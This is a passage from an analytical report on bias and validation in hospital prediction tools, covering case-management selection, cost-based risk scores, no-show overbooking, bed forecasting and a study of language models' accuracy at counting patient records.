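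The ZIP codes were correct, and patients from poor areas did stay longer. A case manager can often help with the causes of long stays, such as a wait for a nursing-home place, but the analysts' plan made patients with these problems less likely to get a case manager.

The analysts spotted the pattern themselves. Chin recalls that they were "horrified by the implications of what would've happened", which suggests that they caught it before any patient lost out, but Chin doesn't say whether the hospital ever used a version of the model. The analysts then worked with James Williams, the hospital's director of diversity, equity and inclusion, and with its Diversity and Equity Committee on formal checks for future algorithms.

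Chin also helped to write a hypothetical version of the case, which appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* as part of *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018). The paper describes an imaginary hospital whose model "might" direct case managers away from Black patients in poorer areas. It explains only in its conclusion that the Chicago project inspired the example, and adds that the analysts and the committee designed a local checklist for building and launching models. Neither account gives the model's accuracy or the number of patients it would have affected. The Chicago case shows that a capable team can build an unfair model by accident, but it isn't evidence of harm to patients.

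Rajkomar and colleagues advise against relying on deletions such as removing the ZIP code as a remedy, because a complex model can often infer a patient's group from other data, and because removing useful information can make predictions worse for everyone.

### Cost as a proxy for illness

A commercial product with a similar fault was already in wide use. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that large health systems used to choose patients for care programmes. By industry estimates, products of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. US device law generally treats such software as administrative.

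The software used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave their doctors further information and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

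The product's makers used cost as a proxy label for the need for care. This was reasonable because sick people usually cost more, insurers record costs precisely, and the programme aimed partly to save money. Most competing products used it too.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their bills and health records from 2013 to 2015. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs the next year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

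This happened because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. All the patients had insurance, but some may have lacked transport or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite research on discrimination and on Black patients' distrust of the health system as possible reasons for the lower spending.

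To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses from the year the software was meant to predict, which no real model could know in advance, so the increase indicates the size of the gap rather than what a better model would achieve.

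The researchers' second experiment is a better guide to that. They trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all patients' costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
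| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those chosen, but the chosen patients accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%. This would disappoint a manager who wants the programme to save money, although Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes mainly prevent sudden crises and don't reduce costs across the board.

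Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, a difference that chance could explain, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illnesses at each score level. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a doctor's review before enrolment will make an unfair list fair.

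### How the maker responded

Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product's maker. Wyden (2024), in a statement to the US Senate Finance Committee, identified the company as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the company behind nH Predict. The maker repeated the researchers' analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores.

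The researchers suggested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 illnesses. They and the company planned to put better labels into a later version of the software. But the 84% comes from an experiment, and the planned change may not have reached hospitals. A health system that uses scores from Optum or a competitor should ask what its own version predicts.

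On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth about the software, Impact Pro. According to the news site Government Technology, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true, but it did not answer the criticism that accurate cost predictions had led to unfair selections.

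In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, the company also argued that the score was "just one of many data elements". This is a better defence, since doctors could consider other information. But doctors at the hospital in the study had it and still enrolled almost the same mix of patients as the scores alone would have produced.

The researchers offered free help to anyone who wanted to remove bias from a health algorithm, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded their 2019 study. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm that sells risk scores, tested two of its own models for Medicare patients using that study's definition of bias and found no sign of it. Milliman has an interest in that result. Such a test also depends on how the tester measures sickness, because counting diagnoses misses people who are ill but have not seen a doctor.

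### Three standards of fairness

Rajkomar and colleagues set out three standards for judging whether a model treats groups of patients fairly, and they consider equal outcomes the most important. The weaker form of this standard requires the model to benefit each group's health similarly, and the stronger form also requires it to narrow existing gaps in health. But a hospital can't observe outcomes before it starts using a model, so it also needs standards it can check in advance.

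Equal performance means that the model makes errors at the same rate in each group. A hospital can compare sensitivity alone, sensitivity together with specificity (the share of non-cases that the model correctly leaves out), or positive predictive values. Equal allocation means that each group receives a proportionate share of the resource, whether or not the predictions are accurate. If a third of inpatients come from poor neighbourhoods, they should get about a third of the case managers' places, perhaps adjusted for how ill each group is.

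Rajkomar and colleagues favour equal performance across groups for an alert that warns of a patient's deterioration. In their example, the alert predicts which patients will need intensive care within six hours, but its developers had too few records of Black patients. If its sensitivity is lower for Black patients, nurses who rely on it will miss more of those who are deteriorating. If its positive predictive value is lower, nurses will see more false alarms about Black patients and may begin to ignore the real ones. Equal allocation would make little sense here, because if one group deteriorates twice as often as another, giving both the same share of alerts would mean missing sick people in the first group or raising needless alarms in the second.

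Case management has a fixed number of places, so giving one to a patient means that another goes without. The records used to train the model may also reflect past unfair treatment, and a prediction that is accurate by those records can repeat it. Rajkomar and colleagues give the example of emergency patients with chest pain. If doctors sent Black women for cardiac catheterisation (a procedure to examine the heart's arteries) less often than they should have, a model trained on those decisions will overlook the same women and still appear accurate. Equal allocation can correct for this because it doesn't depend on the old decisions. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that it can also send more women for a procedure they don't need.

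A hospital usually can't meet all these standards at once. If an outcome is more common in one group and the model makes some mistakes, the model can't have both equal sensitivity and specificity across groups and equal predictive values. Equal sensitivity and specificity also rule out equal shares, unless the model is no better than chance.

### An invented example with 100 places

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients, 500 in group A and 500 in group B, and its case managers have room for 100 of them. The hospital's records show that 50 patients in group A and 100 in group B face a delay that a case manager could prevent. A model finds 44% of these patients in each group and wrongly selects 4% of everyone else:

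| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Facing a preventable delay, according to the records | 50 | 100 |
| Correctly selected | 22 | 44 |
| Wrongly selected | 18 | 16 |
| Places received | 40 | 60 |

The two groups are the same size, and the model has the same sensitivity and specificity for both, but group A gets 40 places and group B gets 60. The positive predictive value is 55% for group A and 73% for group B.

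To make the shares equal, the hospital could take places from the ten selected patients in group B with the lowest scores and give them to the next ten patients in group A. Suppose five of the ten who lose a place face a preventable delay, compared with three of the ten who gain a place. The hospital would then help 50% of the patients with preventable delays in group A and 39% in group B. Equalising the shares would make the error rates unequal and reduce the number of patients with preventable delays who get help from 66 to 64.

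If the records are right, group B has twice as much need and the original split is easier to defend. But the records could be wrong if many patients in group A speak little English and staff without an interpreter never asked them who would look after them at home. If the records missed 50 preventable delays for this reason, both groups really have 100, and equal shares would match their needs better.

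The accuracy figures would be the same in both cases, because the hospital would calculate them from the same records. To tell which case applies, the hospital needs information from outside those records. For example, case managers could interview a random sample of patients from each group, with interpreters where needed, and count the delays they could have prevented.

### What UC Davis found in its own model

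In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), the University of California's health system in Davis and Sacramento published an unusually detailed check of a model it uses. The model predicts which patients will have an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months. Care managers consider patients who score at least 60, and staff then decide with the patient's doctor whether to offer help. The health system based this threshold on how many patients its staff could contact.

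BE-FAIR is a nine-step method for building, checking and running such models, although UC Davis Health (2025) uses the name for the model itself. The steps include involving people who know the affected communities, looking for gaps in the data, and comparing the model's errors between groups. Specialists in population health, equity and information technology worked on it for two years.

Gupta and colleagues tested the model on 114,311 patients. The table shows their results for hospital stays in four of the groups. The share who scored at least 60 is a calculation from their other figures:

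| Group | Had an unplanned hospital stay | Scored at least 60 | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.4% | 8.6% | 39.2% | 20.1% |
| Black | 8.9% | 13.5% | 51.1% | 33.5% |
| Hispanic | 4.9% | 6.8% | 35.1% | 25.2% |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 3.6% | 5.3% | 30.0% | 20.5% |

Whether the model is fair to Black patients depends on the measure. They were the most likely of the four groups to reach the cut-off, and the model's sensitivity was highest for them. But they were about twice as likely as white patients to need a hospital stay and only 1.6 times as likely to reach the cut-off. Among patients who reached it, Black patients were also more likely than white patients to end up in hospital.

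The calibration results are consistent with this. The scores were too high for every group because the developers trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without a hospital or emergency visit, although such visits are much rarer than that. The scores were less inflated for Black and Hispanic patients, so these patients had a higher actual risk than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that predicted total cost, whereas the UC Davis model predicts emergency care and hospital stays.

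The figures for Hispanic patients are the most worrying. These patients were slightly more likely than white patients both to need an unplanned hospital stay and to visit an emergency department, but less likely to reach the cut-off. The AUCs for hospital stays barely show this problem because they are so close, at 0.76 for Hispanic patients and 0.78 for white patients.

The team kept the cut-off at 60 for everyone, reasoning that this reduced possible bias for some groups and made the best use of staff time. Some patients had said they had trouble answering the phone when staff called, so staff began calling at different times of the month. Staff also had training in collecting missing information, and the team wrote a standard text to tell patients that a computer model had selected them.

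These changes are sensible, but Gupta and colleagues do not report who enrolled or whether people who received help had fewer emergencies. Their study therefore shows that a health system can find such gaps, but not that the help became fairer. They estimate that a part-time statistician is enough for the analysis.

### Objections to equal shares

Critics of equal allocation argue that it ignores differences in need. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) uses lung-cancer screening to show how equal allocation can harm every group. Experts recommend a scan for people whose estimated risk is at least 2%, where the expected benefit outweighs the cost and the danger of needless biopsies. In a group from a large screening trial, 74% of Black, 62% of white, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian people met that threshold.

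To screen 62% of every group, doctors would have to lower the risk threshold to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people and raise it to about 2.6% for Black people. Many Asian and Hispanic people would then have scans likely to do them more harm than good, while some Black people who would benefit would go without. Coots and colleagues show that equalising the rate of missed cancers causes similar problems, so their criticism also applies to some forms of equal performance.

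The argument is weaker for case managers. Anyone whose risk is above 2% can have a lung scan, but a hospital with 100 case-management places has to turn away people who would benefit, wherever it draws the line. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want some parity when a resource is scarce, as with kidneys for transplant, even if a healthier patient sometimes goes ahead of a sicker one. They want policymakers to make that choice openly rather than by distorting the estimate of how ill each person is.

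Adjusting the shares for illness, as Rajkomar and colleagues suggest, partly answers the objection. But the adjustment requires a trustworthy measure of illness, and a hospital that has one could train its model to predict that measure from the start.

Equal shares may also create legal problems, because a hospital might have to give racial groups different cut-offs to achieve them, which could count as racial discrimination under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Leaving a biased model alone carries legal risk too. According to FOX 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, New York's officials told UnitedHealth that discriminatory results were unlawful there "whether intentional or not". A hospital could instead reserve places for patients from poor neighbourhoods, whatever their race. This would probably be easier to defend, but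 would not help Black or Hispanic patients who live elsewhere.

The most practical objection is that choosing a better outcome for the model to predict may do more good than changing the cut-off. The maker of the algorithm in the 2019 study removed 84% of the measured bias this way, without using race. The Chicago analysts could have predicted which patients would be ready to leave hospital but unable to go, as the Ontario researchers did for older people. That would have moved patients with nobody at home up the list instead of down.

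A new label can have its own faults. Zink, Morriss and colleagues (2023), in *Building Equitable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, point out that insurance claims show diabetes only if the patient has seen a doctor and the doctor has recorded it. A model that predicts recorded illnesses could therefore underestimate the needs of people who seldom get care, though probably by less than one that predicts spending. Illness is also an imperfect guide to who will benefit from extra help, because some very sick patients already have good support and a less sick patient may need only a phone call to stay out of hospital.

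A hospital should therefore look for a better label before it adjusts anyone's cut-off. If it can't find a trustworthy measure of need, equal shares are a reasonable fallback, provided managers choose them openly and check who benefits.

### What a validation plan must contain

Testing an allocation tool on old records for accuracy is not enough. Zink and colleagues note that a fairness test based on predictive performance would have passed the cost model, because it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. A hospital's plan should contain at least the following:

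1. **A written purpose.** Managers should state what the help is for, who could benefit and what the model predicts, and explain any difference between them. In Chicago, the purpose was to remove obstacles to discharge, but the model predicted who would leave early.
2. **An independent check of need.** Analysts should take patients with the same score from different groups and compare their health, using information that doesn't come from the label. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood pressure and laboratory results. For case management, staff could review a random sample of patients, including some with low scores.
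3. **A trial list.** Before launch, the hospital should run the model on current patients and count who would get the actual number of places, by race, language, neighbourhood and type of insurance. It should repeat the count without any input that might cause trouble, such as the ZIP code.
4. **Error rates and calibration for each group.** The hospital should decide in advance which differences would make it change the model, since some measures will conflict. It also has to look at patients with incomplete records. Gupta and colleagues left out 31,470 people, more than a fifth of the original group, because of missing information. They found no important differences between those people and the rest, but another hospital might.
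5. **A count at every step after launch.** Staff should record whom the model selects, whom doctors approve, whom the hospital reaches, who accepts and who receives help. A fair list can still lead to unfair help if staff telephone only during working hours or only in English.
6. **A test of whether the help works.** If several patients have similar scores and only some can have a place, the hospital could choose among them by lottery and compare what happens to them. It could also introduce the tool on different wards in random order, one of the designs that Rajkomar and colleagues suggest. Either would show whether the patients who get help do better because of it, and, with enough patients, whether each group benefits.
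7. **Someone with the authority to stop it.** A federal panel of experts advises health systems to involve patients from the start, to monitor who receives resources and to withdraw an algorithm if necessary. The panel, whose report is Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, in *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, also wants named people and organisations to be accountable for unfair results. For a case-management tool, that person needs the power to change the label or the cut-off, even if the change means that the average stay falls by less.

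## Overbooking patients who are predicted to miss appointments

Outpatient clinics lose a lot of time to patients who don't turn up. *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows*, by Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues, puts the average no-show rate worldwide at 23% of appointments. A no-show model estimates each patient's chance of missing an appointment. Staff can phone the likely no-shows and offer help, such as transport, or they can double-book by giving a second patient the same slot. With double-booking, patients who do turn up may have to wait.

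### How a no-show model works

Developers train a model on past appointments that patients either kept or missed, then use it to estimate the probability that a patient will miss a new one. *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 inputs for a model of MRI appointments at the University Hospital of Zurich, including the patient's age, job status and distance from the hospital, and how far ahead staff booked the scan (the lead time). The share of earlier appointments the patient had missed was a strong predictor.

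Insurance is another common input in the United States. *Longer Appointment Duration Reduces Future Missed Appointments in Safety-Net Clinics* (2025) examined 28,090 patients at Texas clinics that serve people on low incomes. Compared with privately insured patients, those on Medicaid, the public insurance for poorer people, had 66% higher odds of missing a visit, and the uninsured had 47% higher odds. Patients who lived at least 40 miles away had 21% higher odds than those within five miles. A model that uses these inputs partly measures how hard it is for patients to get to the clinic.

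The predictions are often weak. More than 142 organisations use Epic's no-show model. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested its first version on 92,457 primary care patients in north Texas and found an AUC of 0.58, not much better than guessing. The average prediction was almost exactly right, but the model overestimated the risk for patients with high scores and underestimated it for those with low scores.

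Models can predict no-shows better when their inputs include whether the patient has confirmed the appointment. Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu (2026) used this information at a joint-replacement clinic in *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, and the fifth of appointments with the highest scores included about 60% of all no-shows. But a patient can confirm only after the clinic has sent a reminder, which leaves staff less time to act on the score.

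### What double-booking does to people who attend

A hypothetical clinic books two patients into one 20-minute slot. Each has a 30% chance of missing the appointment, independently of the other.

| Who comes | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49% | One patient waits |
| One | 42% | The patient is seen on time |
| Neither | 9% | The slot is empty |

A slot booked for only one of these patients would be empty 30% of the time, so double-booking helps the clinic. But it is worse for the patients, because it can make them wait for each other. When one attends, there is a 70% chance that the other does too, so if the clinic sees them in random order, each patient who attends has a 35% chance of this added wait.

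It makes sense for the clinic to double-book patients with a high risk of missing their appointments, because two patients who each had a 5% risk would both come 90% of the time, and one would have to wait. But only patients who turn up have to wait because of a shared slot, so the policy penalizes people as likely no-shows even though they kept their appointments. The Association of Health Care Journalists notes that they may also get less time with the doctor. If the doctor runs late, the next patient has to wait too.

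### The study of racial bias in scheduling

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) examines which patients a state-of-the-art scheduling method would place in overbooked slots. It uses simulated data and data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments.

The method looks for the schedule that minimizes a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. It keeps this sum low by putting the patients with the highest no-show risk into overbooked slots or the slots right after them, where waits are longest. Black patients in the data waited about 30% longer than other patients. A method like this can produce such a gap without using race as an input, because the risk scores differ between the groups.

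The researchers then changed the objective to count only the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, rather than that of all patients. The software could no longer lower the cost by making one group wait so that another didn't have to. This removed the gap at a similar total cost, which versions that ignored race could not do.

Harris's description of the result as a "win-win-win situation" in INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021) may be too generous. If the total cost hardly changes and Black patients wait less, other patients may well wait a little more, although sharing the burden is still fairer. In the United States, scheduling by race could raise the same legal problem as setting racial cut-offs for case management. INFORMS notes that the method also works for other groupings, including socioeconomic status, which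 may be easier to defend.

The 30% figure comes from one clinic's data, and no newer field study appears to have confirmed it. It is useful as a warning about the harm an unconstrained scheduler can do, but it is a poor estimate of how long Black patients wait today.

The evidence that predictive overbooking helps clinics is also limited. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several simulations in which it did better than simpler rules. But Oikonomidi and colleagues found only three controlled studies with real patients and judged the effect on no-shows uncertain. Flagel (2026) still relies on that assessment in *Prediction without intervention*.

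### Phoning patients instead

The University of California, San Francisco, considered Epic's model when its inputs still included ethnicity, religion, body mass index and "financial class". It decided against double-booking and, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists, chose to offer likely no-shows flexible appointment times, telehealth visits, and help with transport or childcare. Flagel reports that no-show rates fell by an average of 9% across 12 clinics compared with the year before, though there was no control group.

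Three later trials had control groups. At MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, schedulers phoned patients with a predicted risk of at least 15% of missing their appointment, and offered transport or telehealth to those who said they had trouble getting there. A trial at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia added an automated call that let patients confirm, cancel or reschedule (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients*). In Zurich, a scheduling coordinator phoned MRI patients to remind them.

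| Trial | Patients or appointments | No-shows with calls | No-shows without calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth, 2022 | 5,840 | 33% | 36% |
| Zurich, 2023 | 734 | 21.9% | 22.0% |
| Penn Medicine, 2024 | 59,994 | 9.6% | 11.3% |

According to Flagel, MetroHealth's calls helped Black patients most, cutting their no-show rate from 42% to 36%. *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), from Case Western Reserve University, reported a 36% reduction for these patients, but a fall from 42% to 36% is a reduction of about 14%. At Penn, the share of appointments completed also rose most among Black patients.

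Penn's calls prevented one no-show for about every 59 patients in the group. The effect is small, but the calls need no staff time. Penn found that the higher completion rate lasted over six months among more than 244,000 high-risk patients. The trial's registration, as copied by Syfrah, limits it to English and Spanish speakers who had agreed to receive text messages, so it left out some people who may have the most trouble with access.

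The Zurich result is disappointing, but the trial was small and 42% of the patients in the calling group didn't answer. Those who answered missed fewer scans than those who didn't (18.4% against 26.7%), though that may be because people who pick up the phone are more likely to attend anyway. The model had also become less accurate, partly because the hospital was doing different types of scan from those in the training data.

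*Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) followed nine outpatient services at an English hospital trust, where staff were supposed to phone patients at high risk of missing appointments and offer support such as transport or interpreters. No-show rates fell significantly in three services, all of which were also trying other ways to reduce them. Most staff didn't use the call script, and the researchers saw calls lasting only 20 seconds in which staff offered no help. When one patient asked for transport, a manager said the patient would have to arrange it.

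Some staff also avoided phoning people who didn't speak English as a first language. Observers noticed that some staff seemed to skip patients whose names were "not obviously British". The model had no information about ethnicity, because its supplier had removed such inputs after concerns about bias in the United States. Staff choices could therefore have made outreach meant to improve access widen the gap in access instead, and testing the model would not have revealed this.

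Clinics can also reduce no-shows without scoring patients' risk of missing appointments. *Effects of Booking Horizon Reduction on Cancellation Rates* describes a children's outpatient service that cut its booking window from 12 weeks to four. The combined rate of last-minute cancellations and no-shows fell by 1.02 to 1.85 percentage points. This is about as large as the effect of Penn's calls, though the settings and measures differ.

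### Approving the score together with the action

A wrong score has different consequences depending on what staff do with it:

| Error | Staff double-book patients with high scores | Staff phone patients with high scores and offer help |
|---|---|---|
| The score is too high | A patient who was going to attend may have to wait | The patient gets an unnecessary call |
| The score is too low | The slot may stay empty | The patient gets no help and may miss care |

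How a clinic uses the predictions also affects fairness. In the Texas test of Epic's model, the average predicted risk for Black patients was about 14% below their actual no-show rate. A clinic that phones everyone above a risk threshold will therefore miss some Black patients who need a call, while one that double-books everyone above that threshold will spare some Black patients from sharing a slot. A hospital needs to know which the clinic plans to do before deciding whether the error is acceptable.

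An approval for "the no-show model" should therefore specify the threshold, what staff will do for patients above it and who will do it. For example, a hospital might approve using the score to decide who gets a phone call offering transport, with a threshold of 15% predicted risk of a missed appointment. A clinic manager who later wants to double-book those patients would need a new approval, even though the software hasn't changed. The hospital should also listen to some of the calls, since staff at the English trust often didn't do what it had planned.

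Large health systems may find it hard to track all this. Mount Sinai in New York scores every appointment when staff book it and again each night for the week before, but Flagel notes that the response "varies by department". *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) recorded more than 2.9 million of these predictions over 244 days and found that the model became less accurate in severe weather. A log like this can show that a model is failing, but to find out whether the predictions harmed anyone, the hospital would also have to record which patients each department double-booked or phoned.

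A clinic that wants to overbook can limit the burden on patients. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* proposes at most two double-bookings in a four-hour session, placed towards the middle. A cap reduces the number of people who wait, but the same people could still wait each time. The clinic could instead use the predictions only to decide how many extra patients to book, and share the waiting by seeing everyone in order of arrival. Last year's no-show rate might work just as well for this as a model like the one in Texas, whose average was right but whose individual scores were poor.

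### Is light review enough?

Managers have good reasons to want quick approval. A wrong no-show score usually makes a patient wait longer at the clinic, whereas a missed sepsis case can be fatal. If double-booking causes trouble, the clinic can also stop it the next morning.

Empty slots harm patients as well. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) points out that people who need care may be turned away because the schedule looks full, even though some scheduled patients won't come. Oikonomidi and colleagues cite nearly 5.7 million missed outpatient appointments in the UK's National Health Service in 2019/20. If a six-month review delays a tool that would fill some of those slots, the delay harms the patients who could have had them.

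These arguments are strong for reminders, where the worst likely error is an annoying phone call. They are weaker for double-booking because its errors affect some patients much more than others. In the invented clinic, a patient who attends ten double-booked appointments should expect to wait at three or four of them, while another patient with the same illness and a low score might never wait for this reason. Past no-shows raise the score, so someone who missed several visits while looking after a sick parent may still be double-booked long after that care has ended.

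The waiting could also cause more missed appointments. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) suggests that double-booked patients might miss more visits, leading staff to double-book them even more. If this happens, the model's predictions will appear to have been correct. Nobody has shown that it does, but the Texas study of appointment length offers some indirect support. Patients whose last visit was about 15 minutes longer had 10% lower odds of missing the next one, though this is only an association, and the researchers measured scheduled time, not waiting or double-booking.

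If the wait makes a patient leave before seeing the doctor, perhaps because a work shift is about to start, the patient loses the visit as well as the half hour. That harm is no longer small or easy to reverse. Flagel cites research in which people who missed more primary care appointments had up to three times the death rate of others, even after adjustment for their illnesses. The missed appointments may not have caused the deaths.

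Hospitals are unlikely to learn about these harms from safety reports. Staff seldom think of a 25-minute wait as an incident, and a patient who gives up and goes home may appear in the records as a no-show. Patients who complain will probably mention the busy clinic rather than the score used to overbook it.

A hospital that records when patients check in and when their visits start can look for the problem without a long review, by comparing waits by race, language, neighbourhood and type of insurance before and after double-booking begins. It should also count people who leave without being seen and check whether the same patients are repeatedly double-booked. It could also compare double-booking with phone calls in a randomised trial. This could be quick because staff know within days who attended, and Penn ran its trial of nearly 60,000 patients in four weeks.

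## Forecasting beds and scheduling nurses

Light review suits a forecast of hospital bed use that a manager can read and ignore. It is much less suitable for software that sets the number of nurses on a ward, because patients are more likely to die when nurses have too many of them to look after. Neither tool singles out a particular patient, whereas a no-show score affects someone who can at least complain about the wait.

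### How a hospital forecasts its beds

A hospital can forecast how many beds it will need by adding expected arrivals to its current number of patients and subtracting expected departures. Suppose it has 380 patients on Monday morning. Over the next 72 hours, it expects 225 people to arrive and 215 to leave, including a few who will both arrive and leave in that time, so the forecast for Thursday morning is 390. If the hospital has enough nurses for only 385 beds, it has three days to find more nurses or postpone some operations.

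Planned operations are already in the calendar, and emergency arrivals roughly follow the day of the week and the season. When patients leave depends on how each one recovers and whether they have somewhere to go.

Pennic (2026), in *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations*, describes a new product with two forecasting models. GE HealthCare, which makes scanners and hospital software, launched it on 15 September 2026. Its first users will be Duke Health in North Carolina and The Queen's Health Systems in Hawaii. One model combines past records with live data from the EHR and staffing systems to predict shortages up to 72 hours ahead, for single units and whole hospitals. It also predicts how long patients will wait for a bed after doctors decide to admit them, known as boarding time. The other model estimates each patient's discharge day and updates the estimate hourly as new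 test results, notes and orders arrive. The software then recommends actions to unit managers and to charge nurses, who run a ward during a shift.

A hospital that buys this product for bed planning therefore also gets a discharge forecast for every patient. Those forecasts need closer checks than the bed total does, so approval of the total shouldn't extend to them.

The evidence for the product comes from the company and its partners. GE HealthCare (2025) announced that staff at Duke and Queen's would contribute their expertise to the software's development. Duke was already a customer, and GE HealthCare had earlier helped it introduce machine-learning models for managing patient flow. People who helped design a tool aren't independent judges of it, though they may know better than anyone whether it is useful. No outside evaluation appears to have been published yet. The "up to 72 hours"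 figure is how far ahead the software forecasts and doesn't measure its accuracy.

### Testing a bed forecast

Bed forecasts are unusually easy to test because the hospital can compare them with the number of patients it later counts. The usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss in either direction. The hospital should also calculate this error for a very simple forecast, such as the average for the same weekday over the past eight weeks, because it doesn't need expensive software that can't do better.

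Here is an invented week at a hospital with 400 staffed beds. The software made each forecast 72 hours earlier.

| Day | Patients | Software's forecast | Software's error | Weekday average | Weekday average's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 384 | 386 | 2 | 390 | 6 |
| Tuesday | 388 | 387 | 1 | 392 | 4 |
| Wednesday | 390 | 391 | 1 | 394 | 4 |
| Thursday | 386 | 388 | 2 | 391 | 5 |
| Friday | 416 | 396 | 20 | 388 | 28 |
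| **Average error** | | | **5.2** | | **9.4** |

The software clearly beats the weekday average. But Friday was the only day when the hospital ran out of beds, and the software predicted four to spare, so nobody would have called in extra nurses. A hospital should report errors on its fullest days separately and count how many of those days the software flagged in advance. This requires a long test, because a hospital that runs out of beds on 20 days a year would have only about five such days in a three-month trial, and perhaps none in summer.

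The direction of the error matters too. A forecast that is too high may lead a manager to postpone operations needlessly, while one that is too low leaves patients waiting in the emergency department. Two products with the same average error could differ a lot in how often they make each mistake.

The best time to test the forecast is before managers start using it. If the software predicts 410 patients and the hospital responds by postponing 15 operations, the total may be only 395, and a useful warning will look like a mistake. Running the software silently, without showing managers its forecasts, avoids this problem, as it does with sepsis alerts.

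This is probably enough for a forecast that only informs a manager. The manager sees the actual number of patients every hour and can adjust the plan, and the forecast doesn't decide which patient gets a bed, so an ethics committee would have little to add.

### Asking a language model to count patients

Managers also need simple counts, such as how many of today's emergency patients arrived by ambulance. They often have to ask a data analyst to write a database query. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could answer the same question in seconds.

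Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, tested whether models' answers would be right. They drew small tables, with 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns, from records of 50,000 emergency visits in 2024 at Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York. In one task, a model had to count the visits that met a single condition. In the other, called filtering, it had to count those that met several conditions, including at least one exclusion.

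They chose nine models. These were OpenAI's GPT-4o, two Llama models from Meta (3.1-8B and 3.3-70B), two Qwen-2.5 models from Alibaba (7B and 72B), and four versions of Llama and Qwen that the Chinese company DeepSeek had retrained to reason step by step. They gave the models either a plain request or one that told them to work through the problem in steps. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models:

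| Model | Counting, plain request | Counting, in steps | Filtering, plain request | Filtering, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.6% | 77.6% | 49.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.4% | 70.4% | 46.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.0% | 72.3% | 35.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1% | 42.4% | 21.9% | 35.8% |

These are poor results for tables no longer than one ward's patient list. Adding rows reduced accuracy more than adding columns did. Even when GPT-4o worked in steps, its accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest.

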